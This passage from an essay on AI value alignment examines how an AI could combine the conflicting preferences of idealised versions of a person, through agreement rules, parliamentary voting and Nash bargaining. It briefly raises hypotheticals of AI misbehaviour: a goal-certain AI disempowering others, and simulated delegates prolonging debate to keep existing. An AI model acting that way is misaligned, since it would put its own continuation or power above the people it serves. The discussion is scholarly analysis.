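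| Population | Why it is at least as good as the previous one |
|---|---|
| Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 | (Starting point) |
| The same people at 101, plus a vast number of others at 1 | The original people gain, and the new lives are worth living |
| The same total number of people, all at 2 | If enough people were at 1, greater equality makes up for what the best-off lose |
| The same number of people, all at 3 | Everyone is better off, so this is strictly better |

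The last population must therefore be better than the first. But a fourth principle is that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If the first population is such a population and a life with a welfare of 3 is barely worth living, the last can't be better than the first.

Adding up everyone's welfare avoids the contradiction by giving up this last principle. Averaging welfare instead gives up the first step in the chain, because the new people lower the average. Combining the two doesn't work well either. Suppose an AI adds total welfare to eight billion times average welfare. For eight billion people with an average of 5, both parts come to 40 billion. For 800 billion people with an average of 1, the total contributes 800 billion and the average only 8 billion, so the average barely affects the result. Eckersley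 argues that learning the ranking from human feedback doesn't help, because any complete ranking must violate one of the principles.

He proposes two ways for an AI to be uncertain instead. The first is to leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. At least two comparisons in the circle must then be unranked, because if only one were, the others would settle it. The second is to give each comparison a probability. Any complete ranking breaks at least one of the four comparisons, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or more. An AI could choose the option most likely to be best if its lead was large enough, and otherwise ask for human supervision.

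The difficulty would exist even with only one version, so the theorems don't show that adding causes it. If A and B each have a utility function that covers all these populations, each function already violates one of the principles. A might accept enormous populations with poor lives, and B might reject adding people to a happy world.

Appealing to uncertainty doesn't necessarily avoid the sum either, because the weights in a sum can be probabilities. Eckersley's second method avoids adding utilities by using only the probability that one option is better than another, which leaves out how much better it is. An option with a 90% chance of being slightly better and a 10% chance of being catastrophic could then win. To prevent this, the AI would have to require an even higher probability when the stakes were high, and it would need the utilities again to judge the stakes.

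Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that a powerful AI with a completely certain, open-ended goal will almost always try to disempower others, while one that is uncertain about its goal will tolerate them unless they threaten a wide range of goals. The second claim is doubtful, because money and control over the land would be useful to an AI whether it eventually sided with A or B.

An AI that leaves options unranked also has to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random or looking for a clearly better option, but he admits none of these is ideal. In the land example, doing nothing means keeping the wilderness, which is A's first choice.

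## Acting only where the versions agree

Suppose someone can stay in a democratic country where they will probably be poor, or move to a country where they would live comfortably without any political freedom. They know the facts about both countries and still can't say which choice is better. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give this as an example of a hard choice that can leave a "preferential gap". A person with such a gap has incomplete preferences, because they neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good.

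A gap is different from a tie. If the two lives were tied, a slightly larger flat in the second country would make moving the better choice. But most people torn between the two countries would still be torn if the flat were slightly larger. A utility function can't represent a gap, because it either ranks one option above the other or makes them equal.

If freedom and comfort are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common unit, the weighted sum has a deeper problem than finding the right scale. The methods for comparing utilities mostly assume that there is something to compare, even if we can't measure it well. Suppose version A of the landowner cares about wild nature, version B cares about housing, and these values share no unit. Then no fact about the landowner makes giving version A a weight of 0.5 more accurate than giving it 0.4 or 0.7, even though equal weights look even-handed.

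People trade such values against each other all the time, but that doesn't mean they have put them on a single scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single scale does little harm when people buy groceries or plan a trip, since they are usually willing to settle how much quality is worth in money, or comfort in time. But a person who emigrates after months of doubt has weighed political freedom against other things without necessarily finding an exchange rate that they would apply to the next decision. The paper also cites experiments in which people showed incomplete preferences.

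An AI can represent a gap by keeping a separate score for each value, or by giving each option a range instead of a single number. If staying is worth between 0.4 and 0.7 and moving between 0.3 and 0.8, the ranges overlap, so the AI leaves the two unranked. It can still reject a third country worth between 0.1 and 0.2.

The AI must be careful when swapping unranked options. Suppose the landowner can't rank the city against the wilderness, whether or not the city has a small park. An AI that treated unranked options as interchangeable might trade the city with a park for the wilderness, and then the wilderness for the city without a park, leaving the landowner worse off than at the start. The AI can prevent this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse, but its choices then depend on its history as well as on the options.

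### Which ideal self to follow

The same problem can arise between whole versions of a person. Extrapolation removes wishes that rest on mistakes and adds wishes the person would have if they knew what they were missing. A landowner who loves animals might develop into a patient conservationist, or into a saboteur who burns down building sites. Both versions could know all the facts and have consistent values, and still find each other repulsive.

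Some philosophers argue that nothing can settle such a dispute. We can't prefer one version for being consistent and well informed, because the other is too. Preferring one because it is gentle relies on a value that the person's own extrapolated wishes may not support, which defeats the purpose of basing their good on what they would want. Choosing the version closest to the present person doesn't help either, because the present person still makes the errors that both versions have corrected, so resembling that person gives neither version more authority.

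On this view, the present person should choose which ideal self to follow, much as someone appoints a trustee. The chosen self then judges what is good for the person and doesn't take instructions from them. The present person can make this choice despite the ignorance that was the reason for extrapolating, because every candidate has already had that ignorance removed. Fred can't choose a version of himself who thinks the diamond is in box A. He is choosing only what kind of person to be, and people already make such choices when they turn down a job because they dislike what success in it would turn them into.

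Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend something similar for AI assistants. When a person faces a hard choice, a good assistant helps them make an informed decision and leaves it to them, without pretending to know which option is best. In the earlier example, an AI could describe the lives of A and B and ask the landowner which of the two should decide about the land.

The AI would still have a lot of influence, because it would choose which of many possible versions to describe and how vividly. The landowner might also be unable to understand a version that had a thousand years to think. The method also doesn't extend to a whole population, which has no single present self to appoint a trustee.

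### Ranking only what every version ranks

An AI can avoid comparing the versions if it ranks one option above another only when every version prefers it. A fourth option in the land example, a mine that would ruin the land for good, shows what this rule does.

| Option | A's rating | B's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wilderness | 1 | 0 |
| City | 0 | 1 |
| Mixture | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ruin | −1 | −1 |

Both versions rank ruin last, so the AI rules it out. It leaves the wilderness, the city and the mixture unranked because A and B disagree about every pair. The AI needs no common scale or weights, so multiplying B's ratings by ten changes nothing.

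The agreement rule keeps exactly those comparisons from the weighted sum that don't depend on the weights. If every version prefers one option to another, the sum ranks that option higher for any nonnegative weights that aren't all zero. If even one version disagrees, giving that version all the weight reverses the result. The rule therefore suits an AI that knows nothing about what the weights should be.

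An AI that knows a little more can rank more options. If the versions share a scale and the AI knows that their weights are nearly equal, it can choose the mixture. If it knows only that A's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7, the mixture ranks above the wilderness at one end of the range and below it at the other, so the AI has to leave the two unranked.

Oddly, the rule also forbids the AI from picking one of the three unranked options at random, yet allows it to choose the wilderness outright, which gives B nothing. The random pick is forbidden because it is worth (1 + 0 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.53, to each version, and both prefer the mixture, which is worth 0.6 to each.

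Agreement also becomes rare as the number of versions grows. Suppose each version has a 99.9% chance of preferring the mixture to ruin, independently of the others. The chance that all of them prefer it is about 37% for 1,000 versions and about one in 22,000 for 10,000. Real versions of a person would not be independent, but among eight billion people somebody would probably want the mine. The AI could then no longer rule it out. Dr. Evil would gain nothing by making a trillion copies of himself, but only because he could already block any comparison on his own.

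### Adler's ideal advisers

Some philosophers hold that moral facts depend on what people would prefer if they were rational, well informed and impartial. These philosophers need to explain what happens if such idealized people disagree. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler, 2016) starts with Michael Smith's argument that they wouldn't. According to Smith, a desire is rationally justified only if other people could also see the justification, so fully rational people would end up with the same desires.

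Adler replies that one person might prefer Renaissance painting because it fits the values they have held since childhood, while another prefers modern painting for the same sort of reason. Each can understand the other's justification without changing their mind. The same can happen with impartial moral views. Sarah, for example, might set aside her own position in society and still favour much higher taxes because equality fits the values she and her parents have always held. Smith could exclude justifications that refer to a person's own values, but Adler finds nothing in the concept of rationality that clearly requires this.

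Adler then asks how to combine the advisers' rankings if they could disagree in any way. He assumes that all advisers count equally and that the combined ranking has no cycles. The combined ranking must place one option above another if every adviser prefers it, and at least as high if every adviser finds it at least as good. How it ranks any two options must depend only on how the advisers rank those two.

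The economist Kenneth Arrow had shown that a rule meeting similar conditions can produce a complete ranking only if it lets one person dictate. Adler allows gaps in the ranking, and proves that when there are more than two options, exactly one rule meets his conditions. That rule ranks one option at least as high as another only if every adviser does. An option is better if some advisers prefer it and the rest are indifferent, but if even one of the rest prefers the other option, the two are noncomparable.

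Other rules become possible if the advisers can disagree only in certain ways. For example, no ideal adviser is likely to prefer torturing 100,000 babies to torturing ten. With some limits on disagreement, majority voting never produces cycles and meets the same conditions. But Adler thinks the same pattern of rankings should give the same result whatever the decision is about. If at least one decision with each number of options allows every pattern of disagreement, this requirement brings back the agreement rule for all decisions with more than two options.

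The theorem uses only rankings, so it ignores how strongly the advisers feel. Adler thinks this is reasonable for moral preferences, though not for well-being. We can sensibly say that curing Ron's headaches would improve his life more than a large television would, but it would be strange to say that Ron should give to Oxfam rather than Greenpeace because preventing hunger would make a bigger difference to his "moral satisfaction".

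Extrapolated preferences are probably of both kinds. B may want the city partly to have a comfortable home and partly because B thinks people ought to have somewhere to live. An AI could compare the strength of the first wish with A's enjoyment of the forest and use only the ranking for the second, but it would first have to separate them. Adler also admits that the rule may leave too many options unranked. He suggests that anyone who finds this unacceptable could drop the condition that only the rankings of the two options matter, although he finds that condition intuitive.

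### Degrees of agreement in CEV

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay on CEV treats agreement, which it calls coherence, as a matter of degree, so CEV doesn't require everyone to agree. Coherence increases with the number of people who want something, how strongly they want it, and how settled their views are. Opposition reduces coherence, but muddled opposition reduces it less. Yudkowsky writes that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%.

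He gives no formula, but suppose we multiply the percentage of people on each side by the strength and clarity of their preference, both measured from 0 to 1. If the 60% have a strength of 0.2 and a clarity of 0.5, they score 6. If the 10% have 0.9 for both, they score 8.1 and win. But if we judged the majority's clarity to be 0.7 instead, the majority would score 8.4 and win.

This score is itself a weighted sum that includes clarity in the weight. An AI that used it would have to compare how strongly different people feel, which the strict agreement rule avoids. It would also have to decide how much muddle should count against someone, and people may be muddled about a hard question because they have thought about it more carefully than others.

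The AI then needs different thresholds of agreement for different actions. In CEV, preventing something specific takes less agreement than steering humanity towards something specific. An AI might stop the mine if a fairly small minority clearly objected, but need nearly everyone's support to impose a particular street plan. Whoever sets these thresholds again decides how much each side counts. Requiring 90% support for a city, for instance, gives each opponent as much influence as nine supporters.

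Yudkowsky thinks an AI should need much stronger support to follow our distant future selves' positive instructions than to heed their warnings, because extrapolation becomes less trustworthy the further it goes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think an AI should therefore encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

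However, enough prohibitions can amount to steering. If there are ten possible plans for the land and the AI forbids nine, it has chosen the tenth, even though each prohibition needed only a little agreement. And if objections from 10% of people are enough to forbid a plan, and a different 10% strongly objects to each one, the AI has to forbid all ten. It could avoid this by setting a higher threshold for prohibitions that together exclude a large part of the future. But it would then need a way to decide which groups' objections to accept.

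When humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't yet made, CEV is supposed to keep the options open and wait. If the extrapolation as a whole is too unpredictable or contradictory, a young AI shouldn't guess. Yudkowsky would have it leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or carry out a controlled shutdown. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an Arbital article, adds that a complete lack of agreement would be a sign that the designers had defined extrapolation badly. They should then reconsider the definition, but not try a dozen until one gives an acceptable answer, because the first to pass would probably still have hidden flaws.

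Yudkowsky partly withdrew the rules about agreement before he finished the essay because he had come to think they could make the AI's original design too hard to change. If correcting a mistake by the programmers required broad agreement, a minority could preserve the mistake indefinitely. He now wanted a strong enough win to be able to rewrite the design completely, without a compromise. The rules might still govern everyday decisions in a world that people later chose to live in, but he would include them at the start only if they didn't get in the way of such changes. This gives up some of the protection that agreement offers, since a minority that could block a bad plan for the land might be unable to block a change to the rules that protect it.

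### When leaving things alone favours one side

The Arbital article uses pizza to show how an AI could act on partial agreement. If people agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. This can work even for one person with circular preferences, who would choose onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. The AI can let them pick their own topping and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

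Leaving the toppings alone is harmless because each person can choose their own, but the land can't be both a wilderness and a city. If the AI keeps it wild for ten years while A and B disagree, and the city loses 0.05 of its value to B for each year of delay, B loses 0.5 and A loses nothing. If somebody had already built the city, leaving it alone would have favoured B instead. The two versions' preferences are the same in both cases, so which version benefits depends only on what was there first.

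If the versions rated doing nothing as one more option, they would disagree about it too, and the rule would no longer tell the AI what to do. A reason to prefer inaction has to come from something other than their ratings. One possible reason is that people can usually correct an AI's failure to act more easily than its mistaken actions. Another is that inaction leaves the decision with the landowner. Neither reason applies when delay removes options, for example when a rare species on the land will die out unless somebody intervenes. A and B might then agree to save the species for now, even though they disagree about what should happen to the land later.

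The Arbital article's advice for choosing between two people goes beyond agreement. If two people want juice and the AI can bring only one kind, it should bring one they both like. Failing that, it should look for a kind that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind, and "flip a coin or something" to decide who wins. The AI has to judge how much each person minds, so it is again comparing the strength of their preferences.

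The AI could also avoid collective decisions by giving each person what they would want for their own life. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because the programmers would have to decide permanently where one person's life ends and another's begins. People who started with a collective system could later vote for an individual one, but they couldn't go back. He also worries that an AI that extrapolated only a baby's own wishes might turn it into a kind of super-infant, since a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an adult. He expects most people would want to prevent this, but a purely individual system would give them no say.

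### Agreeing on standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to agree on how AI systems should behave, so that nobody has to combine everyone's preferences about outcomes. They think preferential gaps undermine the usual case for combining preferences, since Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each person has a complete set of them. They also doubt that the preferences people report are the right ones to add up. Suppose most users say in a survey that they would enjoy a language model that could write copyrighted short stories. Adding up their answers shows how much they would enjoy it, but not whether they think it should be allowed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it might be better to give copyright holders a veto.

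They have practical objections too. A single AI that maximised everyone's combined preferences would face the problems of a central planner, who must gather enormous amounts of information and coordinate production for the whole world. Companies and governments also have little incentive to build an AI that treats everyone's interests impartially, and such a system would concentrate a dangerous amount of power. The objection about power applies to any single AI in charge of everything, including one that acts only where people agree.

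Their alternative, which they call contractualist, is to have many AI systems, each following standards that the people affected have negotiated for its role. People with very different ideas of a good life can agree that self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road. In the same way, A and B might agree that nobody may poison the river and that any builder must consult the neighbours. This would rule out the mine and leave the other three options open, as the agreement rule did.

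If people can't reach an agreement, the paper suggests following the standards they would hypothetically accept. Where an AI system has little effect on outsiders, each group could simply run its own. The dangerous cases are those where one group's system seriously harms others, and the paper's hope is that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards for them. It argues that standards will be much easier to agree on than a single scale for all outcomes.

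That seems right for traffic and safety, where nearly everyone loses from a lack of rules. It is less convincing for the land, because the terms A would accept depend on what happens if the talks fail. If the land stays wild until there is an agreement, A can refuse every proposal and lose nothing. If the city goes ahead by default, A has a strong reason to accept the mixture. To predict what the versions would agree to, an AI would first have to decide what each of them gets without an agreement.

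## Bargaining and voting between versions

A weighted sum turns the versions' ratings into a decision without requiring any version's agreement. An AI could instead simulate a negotiation between the versions and carry out whatever they agree on. Each version could then concede matters it cares little about in return for getting its way on those it cares about more.

### The parliamentary model

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed such a negotiation for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. In Bostrom's 2009 description, which *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reproduces, each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the person acts on the result. For example, someone who gives 90% of the seats to egoism and 10%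 to utilitarianism might donate part of their income to a cause that utilitarians think vital, and otherwise live selfishly.

The same procedure works with versions in place of theories. In the earlier example of the two tracts of land, A gets 0.8 from keeping the north wild and 0.2 from keeping the south wild, while B gets 0.2 from building on the north and 0.8 from building on the south. Suppose A has 60 delegates and B has 40. Under ordinary majority voting, A's delegates would win both votes and would have no reason to bargain with B's.

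Bostrom and Ord avoid this by having the delegates believe that a lottery will settle each vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Without a deal, A then expects 0.6 and B expects 0.4. If B's delegates vote to keep the north wild and A's delegates vote to build on the south, each side gives up the tract it cares about less and gets 0.8. Both gain, so they make the deal and both votes are unanimous. The AI always carries out the option with the most votes and never holds the lottery.

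When there is only one decision, the delegates have nothing to trade. If a bare majority slightly prefers the wilderness to the city, and everyone else thinks the wilderness would be a catastrophe, the wilderness wins, although a weighted sum on a common scale would choose the city. A commenter suggested adding dummy decisions to the agenda, which the AI would never carry out, so that delegates who hardly care about the land could trade away their votes on it. This would work only if the delegates couldn't tell which decisions were real, and whoever invented the dummies could change the result by changing what the delegates could trade.

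Bostrom acknowledged that the model was incomplete. He and Ord hadn't said who sets the agenda, and they wanted to forbid blackmail between delegates but hadn't fully defined it.

### Proportional chances voting

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) give a more definite version, which they call proportional chances voting. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, the delegates can trade votes, propose new options or agree to support a compromise. They believe that a lottery will decide the result and that even a small minority might win, so a majority has a reason to find something the minority can accept. No lottery is actually held. Members of a real parliament would soon notice this, but Newberry and Ord can stipulate that their imaginary delegates don't know.

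In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie. Another 30 also count vertebrates and want the linguine, 10 count all animals and want the curry, and 20 forbid pork but accept either of the other dishes. If those 20 chose the linguine, it would win a simple vote with 50. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win after negotiation, because most delegates strongly oppose the pie, the 10 who count all animals strongly oppose eating clams, and nobody strongly objects to curry. They admit the example contains too little detail to prove this.

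A delegation can't gain seats by claiming that more is at stake, so the model limits the influence of versions that care enormously. It also doesn't matter whether the AI counts B as one version with 40 delegates or as ten similar versions with four each, as long as the ten vote the same way.

Misled delegates can agree to deals they would otherwise have refused. Suppose A has 70 delegates and B has 30, and the options are wilderness, city and the mixture that both rate at 0.6. With no deal, A expects 0.7 and B expects 0.3. Now suppose all of B's delegates and 30 of A's agree to vote for the mixture, while A's other 40 vote for the wilderness. A expects 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76, and B expects 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so both sides think they have gained. But the mixture has the most votes, so the AI creates it and A gets only 0.6. A's delegates agreed because they believed they would keep a 40%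 chance of a complete wilderness.

Newberry and Ord think the parliament has an advantage over a weighted sum because it finds compromises more readily. They think a compromise can be better than two extreme options even if it lies below the straight line joining those options on a graph of the two theories' ratings, which means no weighted sum would choose it. In the land example, a mixture that both versions rated at 0.4 would be such a compromise. Proportional chances voting probably would not choose it either. With equal delegations, each side expects 0.5 from the lottery, so delegates who maximise expected utility have no reason to accept 0.4.

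### A parliament for one person

Two writers on CEV have used the model to answer Sobel's "too many voices" objection. In their proposal, the AI simulates versions of a person from various starting times and along different paths of development. It gives some of these versions seats, and they combine their advice into a single answer by voting and making trades.

The proposal also avoids Sobel's objections to the amnesia model, including his worry that an adviser who lived many lives and then suddenly remembered them all might go mad. In the parliament, each version lives only one life, so nobody needs amnesia. The disadvantage is that no delegate has lived all the lives under discussion, so a version who became a monk and a version who raised five children may each misjudge the other's life. The two writers think this might be acceptable in an AI because it needs only a reasonably accurate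 guide to what is good for a person, whereas Sobel was attacking theories that try to define what is good for a person.

They don't claim to have answered another of Sobel's objections, that an ideal version might think the actual person would be better off dead. A version used to a nearly perfect existence might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage. A parliament of such versions could unanimously agree. One reply is that the judgement comes from treating ordinary life as a loss. In experiments, people typically feel losses at least twice as strongly as equal gains, but a version with a consistent utility function wouldn't have this bias. It could compare the outcomes open to the actual person and welcome any improvement.

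If most of the lives a person could lead would drive them insane, an AI that picked the parliament's members at random could fill it with insane versions of that person. Screening them out requires a test of sanity, and reasonable tests might disagree about some versions, such as a hermit who has given up all possessions.

Simulating the delegates also raises a moral concern. A delegate detailed enough to represent a person might have experiences and interests of its own, in which case the AI would be creating someone and might have duties towards them. Such delegates might also act in their own interests, by prolonging the debate to go on existing or by voting for whatever life would make the person most like them. An AI could avoid these problems by working out how each version would rate the options and combining the ratings with a formula, without simulating any debate.

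### Voting with rankings

The formula could use only each version's ranking of the options. Arrow's theorem (1951) limits such formulas when there are at least three options and the formula has to turn every possible set of individual rankings into one complete ranking without cycles. Suppose the formula places one option above another whenever everybody does, and ranks any two options only by how individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that it must then always follow the strict preferences of one particular individual.

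The theorem doesn't apply to Adler's agreement rule, because the rule leaves some options unranked against each other. It also doesn't apply to majority voting on pairs of options, or to the parliament when it takes decisions separately, because both can produce cycles. Newberry and Ord call the parliament's cycles a major theoretical defect of their proposal.

A points system keeps the ranking complete and free of cycles, but the order of two options can depend on a third. Suppose each version gives 2 points to its first choice and 1 to its second. If three versions rank wilderness first, city second and the mine last, and two rank city first, wilderness second and the mine last, the wilderness wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who favour the city then move the wilderness below the mine, the wilderness drops to 6 points and the city wins, even though no version has changed its mind about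 wilderness and city. The two could also misreport their rankings to get this result, although an AI that read the versions' preferences directly would not be fooled.

A weighted sum avoids Arrow's result because it uses the strength of preferences on a common scale, as well as their ranking. The next rule also uses strength but doesn't require a common scale.

### The Nash bargaining rule

The mathematician John Nash published his solution to the bargaining problem in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Among the outcomes and lotteries that leave neither party worse off than that, the rule chooses the one with the largest product of gains:

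$$(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B)$$

Here u is a party's expected utility from the agreement and d is its utility without one. If A and B both get 0 without an agreement, the mixture scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. An even lottery between wilderness and city is worth 0.5 to each, so it scores 0.25. The wilderness for certain scores 1 × 0 = 0, so the AI chooses the mixture. If both rated the mixture at 0.4, it would score 0.16 and the AI would choose the lottery.

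Rescaling one version's utilities doesn't affect the choice. If we multiply B's utilities by ten, B's gain from every outcome is ten times as large, and so is every product. If we add five to B's utilities, we also add five to what B gets without an agreement, so the gains stay the same. The AI therefore doesn't need to compare A's units with B's.

According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), Nash's bargaining rule is the only one that meets four conditions. Its result is Pareto optimal, and it treats the parties alike when their positions are alike. Changing the units or zero point of a party's utility scale does not change the result, and neither does removing options that the rule would not have chosen.

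We can show that these conditions lead to the product by rescaling the utilities so that both parties get 0 without an agreement and 1 from the outcome with the largest product. No other outcome can then have gains that total more than 2. If one did, mixing a tiny probability of it with the first outcome would keep the two gains almost equal while raising their total above 2, so their product would exceed 1, the maximum. We then add every imaginable outcome whose gains total 2 or less. The parties' positions in this larger problem are alike, so the first two conditions select the outcome that gives 1 to each. Removing the added outcomes must not change the answer, so the conditions select the same outcome in the original problem.

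On this scale, the chosen outcome also has the highest total. Nash's rule therefore gives the same result as a weighted sum whose units make the two parties' gains equal, but those units depend on the options and the disagreement point.

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) describes a popular alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which drops the condition about removing options. It gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain that party could have. If A rated the mixture at 0.9 and B rated it at 0.4, this rule would choose a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the mixture and a one-third chance of the city, worth 0.6 to each. Nash's rule would raise the chance of the mixture to five sixths, giving A 0.75 and B 0.5, because 0.75 × 0.5 is slightly more than 0.6 × 0.6. One argument for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is that someone whose best possible outcome improves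 can reasonably hope for more, even if nobody chooses that outcome.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, add weights by using them as exponents:

$$(u_A - d_A)^{p}\,(u_B - d_B)^{1-p}$$

With a weight of 0.7 for A, the weighted sum keeps the wilderness and B gets nothing. With the same weight and a disagreement point of 0, this rule chooses a lottery with a 75% chance of the mixture and a 25% chance of the wilderness. That lottery is worth 0.7 to A and 0.45 to B. If wilderness and city are the only options, the probability of wilderness equals A's weight, so changing that weight from 0.51 to 0.49 lowers the probability by only 0.02.

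But the rule depends only on each version's expected utility, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this leads to the wrong kind of compromise. If every acre matters equally to both versions, splitting the land evenly has the same expected utility for each version, 0.5, as tossing a coin for all of it, so the rule treats the two options as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a charitable budget between two causes would be just as happy to toss a coin for the whole budget. The rule also violates the independence axiom, one of the premises of Harsanyi's theorem. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* similarly finds neither Nash's rule nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule "consistent with rationality".

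### What happens if there is no agreement

In a pay dispute, the disagreement point might be a strike, and both sides can estimate its cost. A and B never meet, so there is no fact about what would happen if their talks failed. The AI's designers have to choose the disagreement point, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that designers usually leave it implicit. The table shows how much this choice matters in the original land example when A and B have equal weights.

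| If there is no agreement | A gets | B gets | Nash's rule chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version gets its worst result among the three options | 0 | 0 | The mixture |
| A coin toss decides which version gets its way | 0.5 | 0.5 | The mixture |
| The land stays wild | 1 | 0 | The wilderness |
| The city goes ahead | 0 | 1 | The city |
| The land becomes a neglected park | 0.5 | 0.1 | A 71% chance of the mixture and a 29% chance of the wilderness |

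The mixture has the highest weighted sum in every row, because the sum doesn't depend on what would happen without an agreement. With Nash's rule, the designers don't have to compare A's units with B's, but they can still decide the outcome by choosing the disagreement point.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three kinds of disagreement point: everyone's worst result, a lottery in which each party's chance of getting its way equals its weight, and something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. They find none of them clearly right. Adding a terrible option that nobody would choose can change the worst result, a problem that also affects range scaling. They suggest reducing this problem by considering only Pareto-optimal options.

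*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores another starting point for moral uncertainty, in which each theory receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to its probability and the theories then trade. For A and B, the AI would give each version half the land and let them exchange parcels. That seems fairer than letting chance give one of them control of everything, but it works only for things that the AI can divide.

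### Cederborg's objection

LessWrong's page on CEV mentions Bostrom's parliament as a model in which those who care deeply about one decision can use much of their limited influence on it. Thomas Cederborg argues in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that such a parliament would give terrible power to a few people who want to hurt everybody else. He imagines a parliament with one delegate per person that votes once on what kind of AI to build next. The delegates must act as if a lottery will settle the vote, so they expect that if they make no deal, one person chosen at random will get their way. This fallback is called a random dictator.

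Suppose 99% of people want a future that is worth 1 to each of them, and the other 1% want to create a hell that is worth −100 to each of the 99%. With a random dictator, each member of the majority expects

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

The majority would do better to accept any offer worth more than −0.01. The minority could demand that the AI use all the world's resources for the minority's own projects, in return for not creating hell. The majority would then get 0, which is still better than the fallback.

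In his 2023 note on LessWrong, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He added that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, potentially including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

How much the minority would get depends on the bargaining rule. Suppose its members value control of all the resources, without hell, half as much as they value hell. If the two groups bargain as equals, Nash's rule gives the minority slightly more than half of the resources. If the rule's exponents are 0.99 for the majority and 0.01 for the minority, the minority gets about 3%. In the discussion of Bostrom's model, a commenter first argued for equal bargaining power, because the random dictator already accounts for each side's weight, but later concluded that the exponents should also reflect the number of delegates.

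Unequal exponents give less protection if only other people's suffering satisfies the minority, because a clever AI can think of ever worse hells. A hell worth −1,000,000 lowers the majority's fallback to about −10,000. Compared with that, the future they want is a gain of about 10,000, and a lesser torment worth −100 is a gain of about 9,900. Under Nash's rule, the two are therefore almost equally good for the majority. In Cederborg's thought experiment, the fanatics would give up a small chance of the worst punishment for a large chance of a lesser one, and nearly everyone else's delegates agree. Forbidding blackmail may not help, because the fanatics would sincerely vote for hell if there were no deal.

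A weighted sum has no fallback outcome, so the minority gains nothing from being dangerous. In every hundred people, 99 would each lose 101 units in hell, so the one fanatic would have to prefer it by more than 9,999 units to outweigh them. Range scaling would limit the fanatic's preference to 1. The sum does worse when a large majority mildly wants to hurt a few people, as in the example of the heretic.

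Changing the fallback can remove the threat, but each alternative has problems. Cederborg points out that if the delegates expected the option with the most votes to win, any solid majority, however narrow, could do anything it liked to everyone else. Plant's division of resources would give the fanatics only 1% of the world, but that would be enough to threaten the majority if a given amount of resources could do a hundred times as much harm as good. If the fallback were to do nothing, it would be worth 0 to the majority, so nobody could use hell to extract concessions. But inaction can favour one side, as it favours A when the land is already wild.

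Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore any preference about Steve unless it counts as concern for his well-being or Steve would approve of the AI including it. The fanatics' votes to punish him would then pose no threat. An inquisitor who sincerely believed that torture would save Steve's soul might still claim to be concerned for his well-being. Cederborg relies on a common-sense reading of "concern for well-being", and extrapolation might also correct the inquisitor's beliefs.

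The same problem could arise within one person. One in a hundred versions of the landowner might despise the person they used to be and want that person to suffer, and the other versions would then have to make concessions to it. An AI could exclude that version from the bargaining, which would be less unjust than excluding a living person. But the AI would still have to distinguish a version that hates the landowner from a stern one that thinks the landowner should give up some comforts.

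### One negotiation or many

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the result of bargaining can depend on how one groups decisions. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between two moral theories. Under the first, reducing extinction risk matters most, and killing one person is slightly better than letting two die. Under the second, not killing matters most, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk.

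On a scale from −10 to 10, letting the two die and spending the money on extinction risk rates 9 under both theories. If Jenny applies Nash's rule to both decisions together, with each theory's worst Pareto-optimal result as the disagreement point, she chooses this combination. If she applies it to each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the expected rating is 0 under both theories. An equally weighted sum on the same scale leads her to the better combination either way.

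An AI can't settle every decision it will ever face in one negotiation. Newberry and Ord describe the same dilemma for the parliament. Voting on each decision separately can leave every theory worse off, just as resetting the scale for each decision can. But a single vote on all decisions would be too complicated to give much practical guidance.

This is a difficulty for *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which includes instructions for a language model to do "virtual bargaining". The model lists the people involved and the possible actions, then works out what those people would agree to under ideal conditions. Under the instructions, it should assume that its answer won't necessarily set a precedent, since people can renegotiate each new case. That prevents one bad agreement from binding everyone later, but also makes it harder for someone to give way now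 in return for a future concession.

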